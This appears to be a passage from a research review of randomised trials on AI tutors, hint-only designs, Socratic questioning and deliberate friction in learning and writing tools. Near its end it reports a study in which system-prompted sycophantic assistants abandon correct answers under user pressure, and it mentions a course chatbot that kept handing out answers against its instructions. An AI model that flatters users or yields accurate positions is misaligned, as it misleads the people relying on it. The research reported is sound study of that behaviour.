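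This is strong evidence that unrestricted AI does not always harm learning, but it has two main weaknesses. Students with AI access were 12.6 points more likely to cheat on the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain up to about a third of that test's gain. The laboratory also kept study time roughly equal, at around 33 minutes. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. In ordinary coursework, many would use the AI to finish sooner, and the researchers caution that total learning could then fall.

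How students used the AI seems to matter. Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort the chat logs by whether the AI mainly worked with the student, for example by explaining concepts, or mainly did the work for them. The table shows each group's gain over students without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Essay, AI allowed | Essay, a week later | Test at once | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
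| AI worked with the student | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| AI did the work | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The second group's essays improved a great deal while they had AI, but the improvement had vanished a week later, which illustrates the gap between performance and learning. However, students chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn anyway. The groups were also small, and neither group's gain on the later test was significant on its own. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that a system that pushed the second group to ask for explanations would have given them the first group's results.

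Other experiments give some support to the idea. Contractor and Reyes compared their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Learners often did worse when the AI could do the practice for them, and often did better when it was designed to coach them. But an AI coach may need little special design. *StudentBench* (2026) tested general-purpose models with little added software and reported that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

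Withholding answers showed no clear advantage in a direct comparison. Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* describes 275 students who worked on a programming task with a tutor that gave only hints, with unrestricted ChatGPT, or with no AI. Both AI groups scored higher on the task than the group without AI, but there were no significant differences in how well students understood the concepts.

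Incentives may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for right answers, including on the unaided tests. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants working on fraction problems were invited to ask ChatGPT for hints, answers or solutions, and were told that their pay didn't depend on how many problems they got right. Under the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, copying answers is a sensible response to those conditions. If so, pushback could be most useful to people with little reason to learn, but they would also have the most reason to get around it.

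### Waiting and trying

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested the effect of delaying access to an AI assistant without changing its answers. In the experiment, 334 university students in Berlin had 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook. One group had only the text, a second also had an AI tutor throughout, and a third had to read for 10 minutes before the tutor became available. The tutor was a GPT-4 chatbot that drew its answers from the course material. Everyone then took a 25-question multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor, and earned money for each right answer.

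The researchers had predicted that reading first would work best. Instead, students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text, while those who had to read before using the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a difference that was not significant. According to the paper's summary, unrestricted access "significantly outperforms" restricted access, but the 0.21 SD gap falls short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.066). It is safer to conclude that the enforced wait had no visible benefit and may have done some harm.

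Students with free access to the tutor still read for an average of 5.7 minutes before their first question, then asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available, and fewer after that. They sent about as many questions in total (7.0 against 6.1), so a shortage of help doesn't explain their lower scores. Fischer and colleagues think the wait made students store up confusion they could otherwise have cleared up at once.

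Students' views supported the wait more than their scores did. On average, students who had the tutor thought a person should read for about 15 minutes before using one. Students who had to wait enjoyed preparing more than students with only the text did. Both tutor groups were also about 0.2 SD more confident about their results than the text-only group, though the scores of the students who had to wait did little to justify this.

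Students took the test immediately, which may have favoured those with free access to the tutor throughout. They devoted somewhat more of their questions to summaries and other memory aids, and somewhat fewer to understanding concepts, though neither difference was quite significant. Memory aids should help with a multiple-choice test a few minutes later, but the study didn't include a delayed test, so it didn't measure whether they help as much after a week.

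Reading for 10 minutes also isn't a desirable difficulty under Bjork's theory, because students don't have to produce an answer. An attempt-first design requires them to produce one. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of such a design, a preregistered experiment in which about 1,200 people practised high-school-level mathematics. Some had to attempt each problem before seeing the answer, and others saw the answer first. In each group, some saw only the answer, while others also saw an explanation from GPT-4. Everyone then solved new problems without help.

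Explanations improved learning whether people saw them before or after trying the problem, but they helped most when people tried it first. This supports asking for an attempt before giving an explanation. The explanations were prepared in advance, so participants couldn't use a chatbot to avoid the practice altogether, as a student at home could.

Kumar and colleagues found a clearer benefit from explanations than Asher and colleagues later did. One possible reason is that Kumar and colleagues' explanations taught reusable strategies, such as choosing a value for an unspecified number to make a problem easier, and participants adopted them. Another is that Asher and colleagues admitted only people who had failed the screening question, who may have known too little to follow an explanation. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that people shown explanations with arithmetic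 errors and wrong final answers learned less than those shown correct explanations but more than those shown only the right answer, so a flawed explanation can still convey a useful method.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a learning tool should ask for an attempt and then help promptly, without adding a timer. Nobody has compared an attempt with an equally long wait in the same experiment, so this advice relies on comparing experiments with different subjects and different kinds of test.

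### Explaining code before using it

Handing a whole task to AI is especially easy in programming. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with AI. Those who used a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code and its purpose than those who used a chatbot. Explain-before-use designs are meant to restore some involvement by requiring people to show that they understand AI-written code before they can use it.

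In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues developed seven techniques to make students think about code written by AI. The simplest, Explain-before-Usage, shows the student the code and asks three to five questions about it, with up to three tries at each. Lead-and-Reveal hides the code, asks what the next step should be, and reveals one line after each right answer. Trace-and-Predict has the student follow the program line by line and predict the values it will produce. The other four have students unscramble the code, type over it, fix planted errors, or write it from an outline.

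In the first study, 82 students each practised with one of these versions or with ordinary AI-written code and an explanation. They then wrote similar programs without AI. The Lead-and-Reveal group averaged 58%, compared with 32% for the ordinary group, but with only 10 or 11 people in each group, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.058). The Explain-before-Usage group's results were unremarkable. Students said that this version made them think, but some complained that its questions were about isolated lines and didn't help them understand the program as a whole. Planted errors confused many students and caused more frustration than ordinary code.

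In the second study, 42 students used improved versions of Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict, as well as ordinary code, each for a different topic. On the unaided test, they averaged 64% after using Trace-and-Predict, 58% after ordinary code and 55% after Lead-and-Reveal, which had scored highest in the first study. The differences were not significant. The test only required students to fill in missing lines, which may be a poor measure of whether they could plan a program, the skill that students practise with Lead-and-Reveal.

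Kazemitabaar and colleagues still call Lead-and-Reveal the most effective technique, mainly because students' confidence matched their scores better with it. The evidence for that better match is weak. Confidence and score correlated at 0.26 with Lead-and-Reveal and 0.16 with ordinary code, and the paper reports no test of the difference. The *p*-value for the 0.26 correlation (0.017) is what 84 observations would give, which suggests that the analysis treated each student's two test tasks as if they came from different people. With 42 observations, one per student, it would be about 0.10.

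Students took about 8 minutes with ordinary code, 14 with Lead-and-Reveal and 21 with Trace-and-Predict. Lead-and-Reveal didn't feel measurably more demanding than ordinary code, even though its questions were harder to answer than those in Trace-and-Predict. As with the fence problems, people seem to tolerate extra work when each answer moves them closer to a solution.

A stricter design checks the quality of the explanation. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes an "Explanation Gate", a window that blocks AI-written code until the user explains its causal logic. A second model judges the explanation and rejects it if it only describes what appears on the screen, which makes it harder to get past the step by typing just anything. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) reports that 16 of 26 people succeeded under a similar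 rule, which let them use AI only after explaining their intentions, compared with 18 of 26 who had no AI. These groups are too small to rule out a considerable benefit or harm to learning.

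## Randomised trials in schools and universities

Laboratory experiments on learning usually last about an hour, and participants have little to do except use the tool they are given. Students on a real course can ignore an AI tutor, repeatedly ask it for the answer or use a different chatbot at home. Trials in schools and universities capture this behaviour, and some end in exams that count towards a grade.

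### Hints instead of answers

The school trial mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, also tested a remedy. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey, who practised maths they had already covered in class and then took an exam without help. One group practised with a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a tutor based on the same model that had input from teachers and instructions to give hints rather than answers. The control group had only their textbook and notes.

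The tutor raised practice scores by 127%, far more than the open chatbot did. But the tutor's users scored about the same as the control group on the exam, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where some of the researchers work. So the hints removed the harm but had no advantage over studying from a textbook. This is useful to a school whose pupils would otherwise use an open chatbot, but gives little reason to introduce AI where pupils don't use it.

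Bastani and colleagues think the open chatbot did harm because pupils used it as a "crutch". Why the tutor didn't help is less clear. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that pupils may have lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them the answers. But pupils with the tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, which seems unlikely if they had lost interest. The hints may instead have helped them complete steps they couldn't yet do alone. The trial wasn't able to establish which explanation is right. It also couldn't isolate the effect of the hints, because the tutor had the teachers' input as well.

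Guidance did much better in a later university trial, *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (Li, Liu and Ye, 2026). According to *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the paper, 583 students on 12 analytics courses practised with a search engine, standard ChatGPT or a "guided discovery" version. The guided version used the same model with about 200 words of extra instructions to break problems down and supply background knowledge, but never give the final answer.

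Students who used standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher than the search-engine group in practice, but 4.18 points lower on a paper exam without AI. The guided group scored 9.23 points higher than the search-engine group on the exam. Guided students spent about half a minute longer on each problem than students with standard ChatGPT, so some of their gain may come from extra practice time. Students who already knew the subject better gained more from guidance. These figures suggest that withholding answers can raise exam scores and not just prevent a loss, but the review that reports them gets the researchers' names wrong, which is a reason for some caution.

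### Pupils who didn't ask

A tutor that responds only to questions can help only the pupils who ask them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The schools already ran daily maths sessions for pupils below grade level. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in those sessions. Pupils could open Khanmigo, a Socratic tutor, with one click from any exercise. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included practice software without conversational AI.

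The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD per school year across the two years, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year. Only the second-year estimate was statistically significant, and the two years did not differ significantly. The licence cost about $15 per pupil per year, so even a small gain might be worth paying for.

These averages include pupils who left the remedial sessions as their scores improved. After adjusting for this, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for pupils who took part throughout the second year. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, treats this as the main result in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. But the estimate only rescales the same averages, and it assumes that pupils stopped benefiting when they left the sessions. If some of the benefit lasted, 0.14 SD is too high.

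The AI tutor, Khanmigo, probably contributed little to the gain. Pupils improved by about 0.007 SD per hour of practice, which is between two figures from earlier research on Khan Academy without the tutor. That research found about 0.005 SD per hour on average, and about 0.009 SD in the classrooms that made the best use of their practice. Among pupils with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills per week had higher scores. After the researchers accounted for skills mastered, pupils who chatted more did not have higher scores. Pupils chose how much to chat, so this comparison is only suggestive.

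Oreopoulos and Low also had message records for 563 pupils in the second year. Of these, 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
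| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer or similar | 12.6% |
| Something off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to interpret. They might show minimal effort, but a Socratic tutor asks questions that often call for a number or a short phrase. The low rate of use is a clearer problem. If a tutor would raise scores by *e* when pupils used it after every mistake, and they use it after a share *q* of mistakes, then its average effect is roughly

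average effect = *q* × *e*.

Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 SD on average. An equally effective AI tutor that pupils used after 17% of their mistakes would raise scores by about 0.05 SD. Making the tutor twice as effective would bring the gain to 0.10 SD, while persuading pupils to use the original tutor after 70% of their mistakes would bring it to 0.21 SD. These estimates hold only if benefits rise in proportion to use, which may not be true if the pupils who ask for help are the ones who need it least.

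The same limit applies to any optional form of pushback, including a critic that an adult has to switch on. It also makes small average effects hard to interpret, since they could come from a weak tutor that everyone uses or a strong one that few people use.

In January 2026, Khan Academy changed its website so that its tutor, Khanmigo, opened by itself shortly after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Pupils could still carry on without replying.

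### Help that starts with the mistake

With a stronger default, the tutor starts a conversation when a pupil gets something wrong, as in the fence experiment by Asher and colleagues. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a similar approach with more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district. Their software had videos, exercises and worked solutions. A randomly chosen half of the pupils also had an AI tutor that took them through their mistakes step by step and avoided giving direct answers. Separately, half the pupils had a mastery rule, which required them to get three answers in a row right before moving on. The practice lasted one class period, and a short test followed about a week later.

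The researchers expected the mastery rule to give pupils a reason to use the tutor, since copying one answer wouldn't help them with the next question. Among pupils without AI, the rule raised the share who got three in a row right on the first exercise by 29 percentage points. It did not improve their scores a week later, so a run of right answers during practice was a poor sign of lasting learning.

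Among pupils under the mastery rule, those with AI scored about 3 points higher on the later test question that matched their first exercise. This gain was only marginally significant, but it was almost as large as the gain from practising at all. Pupils with AI did no better on the equivalent question from a topic they hadn't practised.

The AI also slowed pupils down. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next question right but took longer to do so, and they completed fewer questions overall. Because lesson time is fixed, a school has to decide whether better work on early exercises is worth covering fewer topics.

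*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools that used Eedi, a maths platform. When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, some received a pre-written hint about that mistake. Others chatted with a human tutor or with LearnLM, a Google model prompted to ask Socratic questions. Human tutors checked every LearnLM message and could edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

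| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second row is the better measure of learning because pupils answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. Supervised LearnLM clearly outperformed written hints, by 10 percentage points. Its 5.5-point lead over human tutors is less certain, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4. Conversation had a much larger effect on the question pupils had just discussed than on the next topic.

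This is good evidence for a Socratic tutor with a human supervisor, but weaker evidence for one without. The supervisors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, most often (44% of edits) to adjust the pace so that pupils didn't become exasperated. One supervisor said that LearnLM asked pupils to explain answers they had already got right, and that a typical reply was "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" An unsupervised tutor would have carried on asking. Oreopoulos and Low also note that the platform presented the tutor to pupils as human, which may have made them more willing to reply.

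Teachers can also build the tutor into the lesson. Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI tested this in a preregistered trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms built two of the four weekly maths lessons around Gemini's guided-learning feature. They introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Gemini asked guiding questions in about 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2%.

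In the Sierra Leone classrooms with Gemini, 69% of pupils reached the requested 12 hours of use, and scores rose by 0.26 SD compared with ordinary lessons. The contrast with Khanmigo suggests that low use is not inevitable. But the trial tested a whole way of teaching, with devices, pair work and discussion. No class used an ordinary chatbot in the same kind of lesson, so we can't tell how much the guiding questions contributed.

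Pupils who started out stronger in maths gained more. The estimated benefit rose by about 0.2 SD for each standard deviation of initial ability, so a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. The Google team suspects that motivation and weak reading or digital skills held some pupils back. Li, Liu and Ye's students showed a similar pattern. Beginners may find a tutor manageable, as they did in the fence experiment, but still learn less from it than stronger students.

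### Tools designed by lecturers

Most of these trials tested one tool designed by researchers or a company. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, helped lecturers build whatever AI tools they thought would suit their students. The preregistered trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three terms, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, optimisation and data analysis. The researchers grouped similar classes, then randomly chose which classes would introduce AI immediately and which would wait a term.

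They measured learning with exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. To allow for differences between classes, they compared each class with its own past results:

effect = (change in classes with AI) − (change in classes still waiting).

For example, if average scores rose by 0.3 SD in the first set of classes and by 0.1 SD in the second, the estimated effect would be 0.2 SD. The actual estimate was 0.32 SD when the researchers analysed individual students (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) and 0.26 SD when they analysed class averages (0.02 to 0.51). Both intervals include very small and large effects. Attendance, other measures of engagement and course ratings did not change detectably.

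Lecturers in 19 classes built coaching agents that used some form of Socratic questioning. Eighteen classes had AI tutors for practice, exam preparation and feedback, 25 had tools for navigating the course, and fewer had simulations or role-play. The average class used AI for three teaching purposes, so students with a Socratic coach often had other tools as well. Li and colleagues say the trial was too small to distinguish the effects of different tools.

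The class-level estimate has a standard error of 0.12 SD. If half of the classes with AI had a Socratic coach and half did not, the standard error of the difference between them would be roughly 0.17 SD. The difference would then have to exceed about 0.33 SD to be statistically significant, which is more than the estimated effect of all the tools combined.

There may have been little contrast to find. Most lecturers required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they received an answer, so this form of pushback was not limited to the Socratic coaches. Some tools also didn't work as intended. One lecturer rewrote a prompt several times, but the chatbot "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

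Of the students' comments about what they valued in the AI, 49% mentioned practice and exam preparation, and only 2% mentioned support for critical thinking. Unlimited practice questions are a plausible explanation for better exam results, though students may not notice what helps them learn.

Li and colleagues attribute their success to letting lecturers design the tools, because earlier trials of centrally designed AI had found harm. That explanation is untested, since no class used a centrally designed tool. Lecturers in the AI group also spent time rethinking how to help their students, which could have improved their teaching in other ways. The researchers excluded classes in which the lecturer, curriculum or assessments had changed substantially, but this wouldn't remove any effect of lecturers becoming more attentive.

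### Emails about how to ask

Students can also get pushback from an ordinary assistant by asking for it. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested whether a university could persuade them to ask. About 300 students on an econometrics course in Chile had access to an assistant that Gallegos built in ChatGPT from ten semesters of course materials. Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third received three emails encouraging them to use it. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, but exam results did not improve.

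Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again and sent about half of them three emails on how to use the assistant. According to *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, a summary Gallegos wrote for J-PAL, a research network specialising in randomised trials, the emails included prompts to copy. Students could use these to instruct the assistant to act as a tutor, work through concepts step by step before giving a final answer, set practice questions and help find mistakes in their reasoning.

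Students who received this guidance scored 0.21 SD higher on the final exam and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass it. Their scores improved on open questions that required structured reasoning, with no detectable change on multiple-choice questions. They also rated the assistant 0.38 SD more useful than the other students did, so the change towards step-by-step help didn't put them off.

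The emails probably helped in other ways besides making the assistant Socratic. The share of students who reported using it mainly as a tutor rose by only 10 percentage points. To account for the entire gain, those students would have needed to improve by about 2.1 SD each, which isn't believable. Others may have used the practice questions or checked their answers more carefully without changing how they described their use. The emails are less likely to have worked simply by reminding students to study, because the emails before the midterm also mentioned exam preparation and had no effect, although the two sets of emails preceded different exams.

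The result is encouraging for optional pushback, but these students had a strong reason to use it. They had to pass this demanding course to enter the master's stage of their degree, so spending a few minutes copying a prompt could benefit them greatly. A pupil who gets one remedial exercise wrong has much less reason to start a conversation about it. This difference fits the argument of Vasconcelos and colleagues that people make more effort when the reward is larger.

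### Whether questioning changes later habits

Most students will eventually use an AI system that doesn't withhold answers, so it matters whether a Socratic tutor leaves them with better habits. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, tested this in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Over six weeks, students completed three programming labs with one of two tutors based on GPT-5. They then worked in teams on a three-week project, during which they could use an unrestricted chatbot with the same course materials.

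Suppose a student asks for code that keeps a robot on a line. The Socratic tutor would push back on the student's understanding of the problem by asking a question, perhaps about what the robot should do when its left sensor loses the line. The other tutor, designed to teach better prompting, would push back on how the student asked for help, rejecting the request as too vague or too focused on getting a solution. It would suggest two better prompts and answer only when the student chose one or wrote an acceptable version.

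In the first lab, students using the Socratic tutor did much worse on the programming tasks than the other group (0.8 SD, *p* = 0.001), but there was no significant difference in the second or third. Learning did not differ significantly between the groups in the first two labs. In the third, which 66 students attended, the Socratic group improved by 0.72 SD more than the other group from the pre-test to the post-test (*p* = 0.01).

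That figure overstates the Socratic group's final advantage. Its members had started the third lab 0.52 SD behind, so they finished only about 0.2 SD ahead. Some of the improvement may have occurred because people with unusually low scores tend to do better next time. The two tests also differed in format, with written explanations before the lab and multiple choice after it.

During the third lab, students in the two tutor groups wrote similar kinds of prompts. But among the 52 students who used the unrestricted chatbot for their project, those who had worked with the Socratic tutor were more likely to ask questions aimed at understanding. Brender and colleagues found that asking such questions predicted better understanding of the project, which experts assessed in a 45-minute oral exam for each team. The Socratic tutor may therefore have helped students form a habit that lasted at least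 three weeks without the tutor, even though they saw the tutor as less efficient.

This is the most direct evidence on whether habits carry over, but it is thin. Use of the project chatbot was voluntary, and 52 people are a small and possibly unrepresentative part of a course with 172 students. Each team got a single exam score, and some team members had not been in the experiment. No group started with an ordinary chatbot, so the study can't show whether the Socratic tutor improved students' habits or the prompting tutor made them worse. Brender and colleagues cite earlier work in which an interface that guided people towards better prompts helped only while the guidance was there.

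*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 65 secondary-school pupils revised argumentative essays with either MAIKE, a structured Socratic tutor, or a general educational chatbot that used the same language model and screen layout. MAIKE looks for weaknesses in an essay, generates eight critical questions about them and chooses one to ask first. It discusses the pupil's reasoning in a "Think" mode, then helps plan a revision in a "Write" mode, but leaves the writing to the pupil. The general chatbot had the same two modes, so the trial mainly tests the effect of MAIKE's diagnosis and structured questioning.

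Pupils using MAIKE spent 56% of their dialogue on ideas, compared with 44% for those using the plain chatbot, and switched more often between discussion and editing. Yet only about 40% of all the pupils improved their essay scores, and Favero and colleagues do not claim that MAIKE produced better essays. Essays improved more when pupils carried an idea from the discussion into a revision, but pupils who did this may have been better writers to begin with. The pupils also had a chatbot available while revising, so the researchers would have needed a second essay, written without one, to test whether pupils had learned to question their own arguments.

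### The trials compared

The effects in this table come from different tests, over periods ranging from a single lesson to two school years, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Design | Comparison group | Unaided outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open GPT-4 chatbot, Turkey | Textbook and notes | Maths exam | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 tutor limited to hints, Turkey | Textbook and notes | Maths exam | About the same |
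| Guided-discovery chatbot, 12 analytics courses | Search engine | Paper exam | 9.23 points higher |
| Khan Academy with optional Khanmigo, Tennessee | Usual remedial lessons | Standardised maths test | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher per year |
| AI help after mistakes, with mastery rule, Tennessee | Same software and rule without AI | Practised question a week later | About 3 points higher, marginally significant |
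| Supervised Socratic tutor, UK | Pre-written hints | First question on the next topic | 10 points higher |
| Teacher-led lessons with Gemini, Sierra Leone | Ordinary lessons | Maths test | 0.26 SD higher |
| Lecturers' own AI tools, 19 universities | Classes that waited a term | Course exams | 0.26 to 0.32 SD higher |
| Emails on tutor-style use, Chile | Same assistant, no emails | Final exam | 0.21 SD higher |
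| Socratic tutor, EPFL | Tutor that improves prompts | Test after the third lab | 0.72 SD more improvement, from a lower start |
| Structured Socratic writing tutor, secondary school | Plain chatbot | None | Not measured |

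## What users say about pushback and which assistant they choose

A school can decide which tutor its pupils use, but most adults choose their own assistant and can leave one that annoys them. Researchers measure users' reactions to pushback in four ways that are easy to confuse: workload (the effort a task takes), frustration (how irritating it feels), trust (the belief that an assistant is capable and honest), and choice (which assistant people pick when they have alternatives). A manager might find that an assistant's questions about her supplier take effort to answer but don't irritate her, or she might trust its criticism and still use a more agreeable assistant the next day.

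### Effort and frustration

Chen and Gero had 24 people each write eight texts of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one text with an ordinary chatbot, one with no AI and six with chatbots that had some kind of built-in friction. They rated each experience right afterwards. Later in the session, after an interview and 50 sums to clear their short-term memory, they tried to reproduce what they had written.

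The table shows how average scores differed from those with the ordinary chatbot. The effort and frustration scores come from a standard workload questionnaire whose scales usually have about 20 steps. Ownership, the feeling that the text is one's own, is scored out of 5, and recall from 0 to 1.

| Design | Effort | Frustration | Ownership | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts of at least 20 words, with replies half as long | +8.8 | +7.6 | +1.9 | +0.23 |
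| Reply visible for 15 seconds at a time | +7.5 | +7.5 | +1.2 | +0.29 |
| Questions only | +9.2 | +6.5 | +2.3 | +0.40 |
| One sentence per reply | +6.9 | +5.8 | +1.4 | +0.21 |
| Reply visible only while holding down four keys | +5.9 | +5.7 | +1.0 | +0.23 |
| User drafts an answer first | +4.0 | +2.3 | +1.0 | +0.07 |
| No AI | +6.1 | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.50 |

All six friction designs raised overall workload and ownership. People averaged about 3.2 minutes per short text with the ordinary chatbot, 4.5 minutes without AI, and between 5.2 and 6.6 minutes with the friction designs.

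Some of the alternatives to the ordinary chatbot took more effort than others but frustrated people less. Writing alone took more effort than using the chatbot that asked for a draft first, yet it was the least frustrating of the seven alternatives. The questions-only chatbot took the most effort but was less frustrating on average than the long-prompt rule or the timer. The questionnaire's overall workload score includes frustration, so a study that reports only the total can't show this difference.

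People mostly complained that they got too little back for their effort. One participant objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words." Another called it a waste of time to keep unlocking a reply that the chatbot had already written. People minded the draft-first chatbot least, possibly because it asked for only one contribution and then gave a full answer that built on the user's own draft.

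The draft-first chatbot was also the only one of the six that did not significantly improve recall. Its users could still copy the model's prose after stating a view. The questions-only chatbot gave its users no prose to copy, so they had to write the text themselves, and they remembered it nearly as well as people who had no AI. This is weak evidence about learning, because the test came within the hour and covered only people's own words. Nobody scored the quality of the texts either.

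The order of the designs is less certain than it appears in the table. Chen and Gero compared each design only with the ordinary chatbot, and with 24 people, most of the differences in frustration between designs could be due to chance. The clearest exception is the low frustration with the draft-first chatbot.

### Ways around the constraints

Some participants followed the rules in ways that defeated their purpose. One got past the long-prompt chatbot's check against padding by adding strings of repeated letters to an ordinary request. Another pasted the model's earlier replies into new prompts to reach the required length. Chen and Gero had already disabled copying from the timed chatbot after early tests, so that people couldn't move the reply elsewhere and read it at leisure.

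Other adaptations kept people involved in the writing. People sent the one-sentence chatbot an average of 6.0 messages per text, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary chatbot. One person asked it in turn for a thesis statement, a first claim, an explanation and some evidence. When replies were hard to keep on the screen, people asked for shorter ones. One person said "I just wrote it myself" after giving up on the timed chatbot's replies.

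That last response is a success if the design was meant to stop people from copying AI text, but not if it was meant to have them reason with the AI's help, because the friction drove the user away before that could happen. A manager who has to wait for a timer whenever she asks about her supplier may likewise decide alone, with nobody to question her one-sided account.

When Chen and Gero asked people to describe their ideal assistant, many wanted one that could switch between questions and direct help. One participant thought Socratic questions were useful for studying but should be optional for writing. Making the questions optional would remove much of the annoyance, but people might not choose them. The pupils who had Khanmigo one click away rarely used it when they made mistakes.

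### Why some people welcome friction

A person may want questions while forming a view and facts an hour later, so some apparent differences between users are differences between stages of a task. One participant in Chen and Gero's study had already decided what to argue and wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts", so the questions-only chatbot kept asking for work that was already done. Another participant found its questions useful because they suggested directions to think in.

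In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) argue that people also differ in their "friction disposition", a tendency to see resistance as an invitation or an obstacle. They gave six designers an AI tool for generating product ideas. After a session with ordinary output, the designers used versions that hid every second word, revealed the text one word at a time, or described each idea only through a cryptic metaphor.

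One designer called the metaphors liberating and used the slow version's delays to think of her own ideas. Another treated decoding the output as a game. A third barely noticed the missing words, because she always scanned AI text for keywords. A fourth, who had copied the AI's ideas word for word in the ordinary version, said of the friction, "I don't like it at all. It's just annoying." This is awkward for people who build these systems, since the person who relied on the AI most was among the least willing to accept a remedy.

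Before the sessions, the researchers judged from interviews that two of the six participants had a low tolerance for ambiguity, meaning they were uncomfortable with unclear or incomplete information. The same two later rejected the friction. With six people, this match would occur by chance one time in 15, and the same researchers interpreted both the interviews and the reactions. One of the two coped better at first and gave up only on the metaphors, which always came last, so fatigue may explain part of the reaction. Hidden words and riddles don't test reasoning, so people might respond differently to a counterargument.

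Enjoying thinking doesn't seem to be enough to make someone like friction. In the meal experiment, people high in need for cognition trusted the forcing designs less than ordinary explanations, although they gained more from them. They may resent being made to think hard when they already do. People who had come to practise algebra found a Socratic tutor less frustrating than being told the answer, so a person's purpose could matter more than their personality.

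Kocaballi and colleagues suggest telling users what the friction is for. A message that the tool shows fragments "to help you build ideas, not copy them" would at least stop people from assuming it is broken. They also recommend giving users an easy way out of the friction, though they acknowledge that this may defeat its purpose. They did not test either proposal.

### An assistant that puts accuracy first

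Friction delays or limits an answer, but an assistant can also push back by disagreeing. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used system prompts to give the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, different characters. The "objective" assistant was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change, and stay respectful. A second assistant was mildly sycophantic, a third was strongly sycophantic, and a fourth had no special instructions.

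The researchers first tested these assistants with a simulated user that repeatedly argued for wrong answers. They then ran two studies with different participants. In one, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the other, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from an assistant and revised them.

| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
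|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers after pressure from a simulated user | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions that left the person less confident | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Words added to the email after feedback | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Improvement in email score (out of 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

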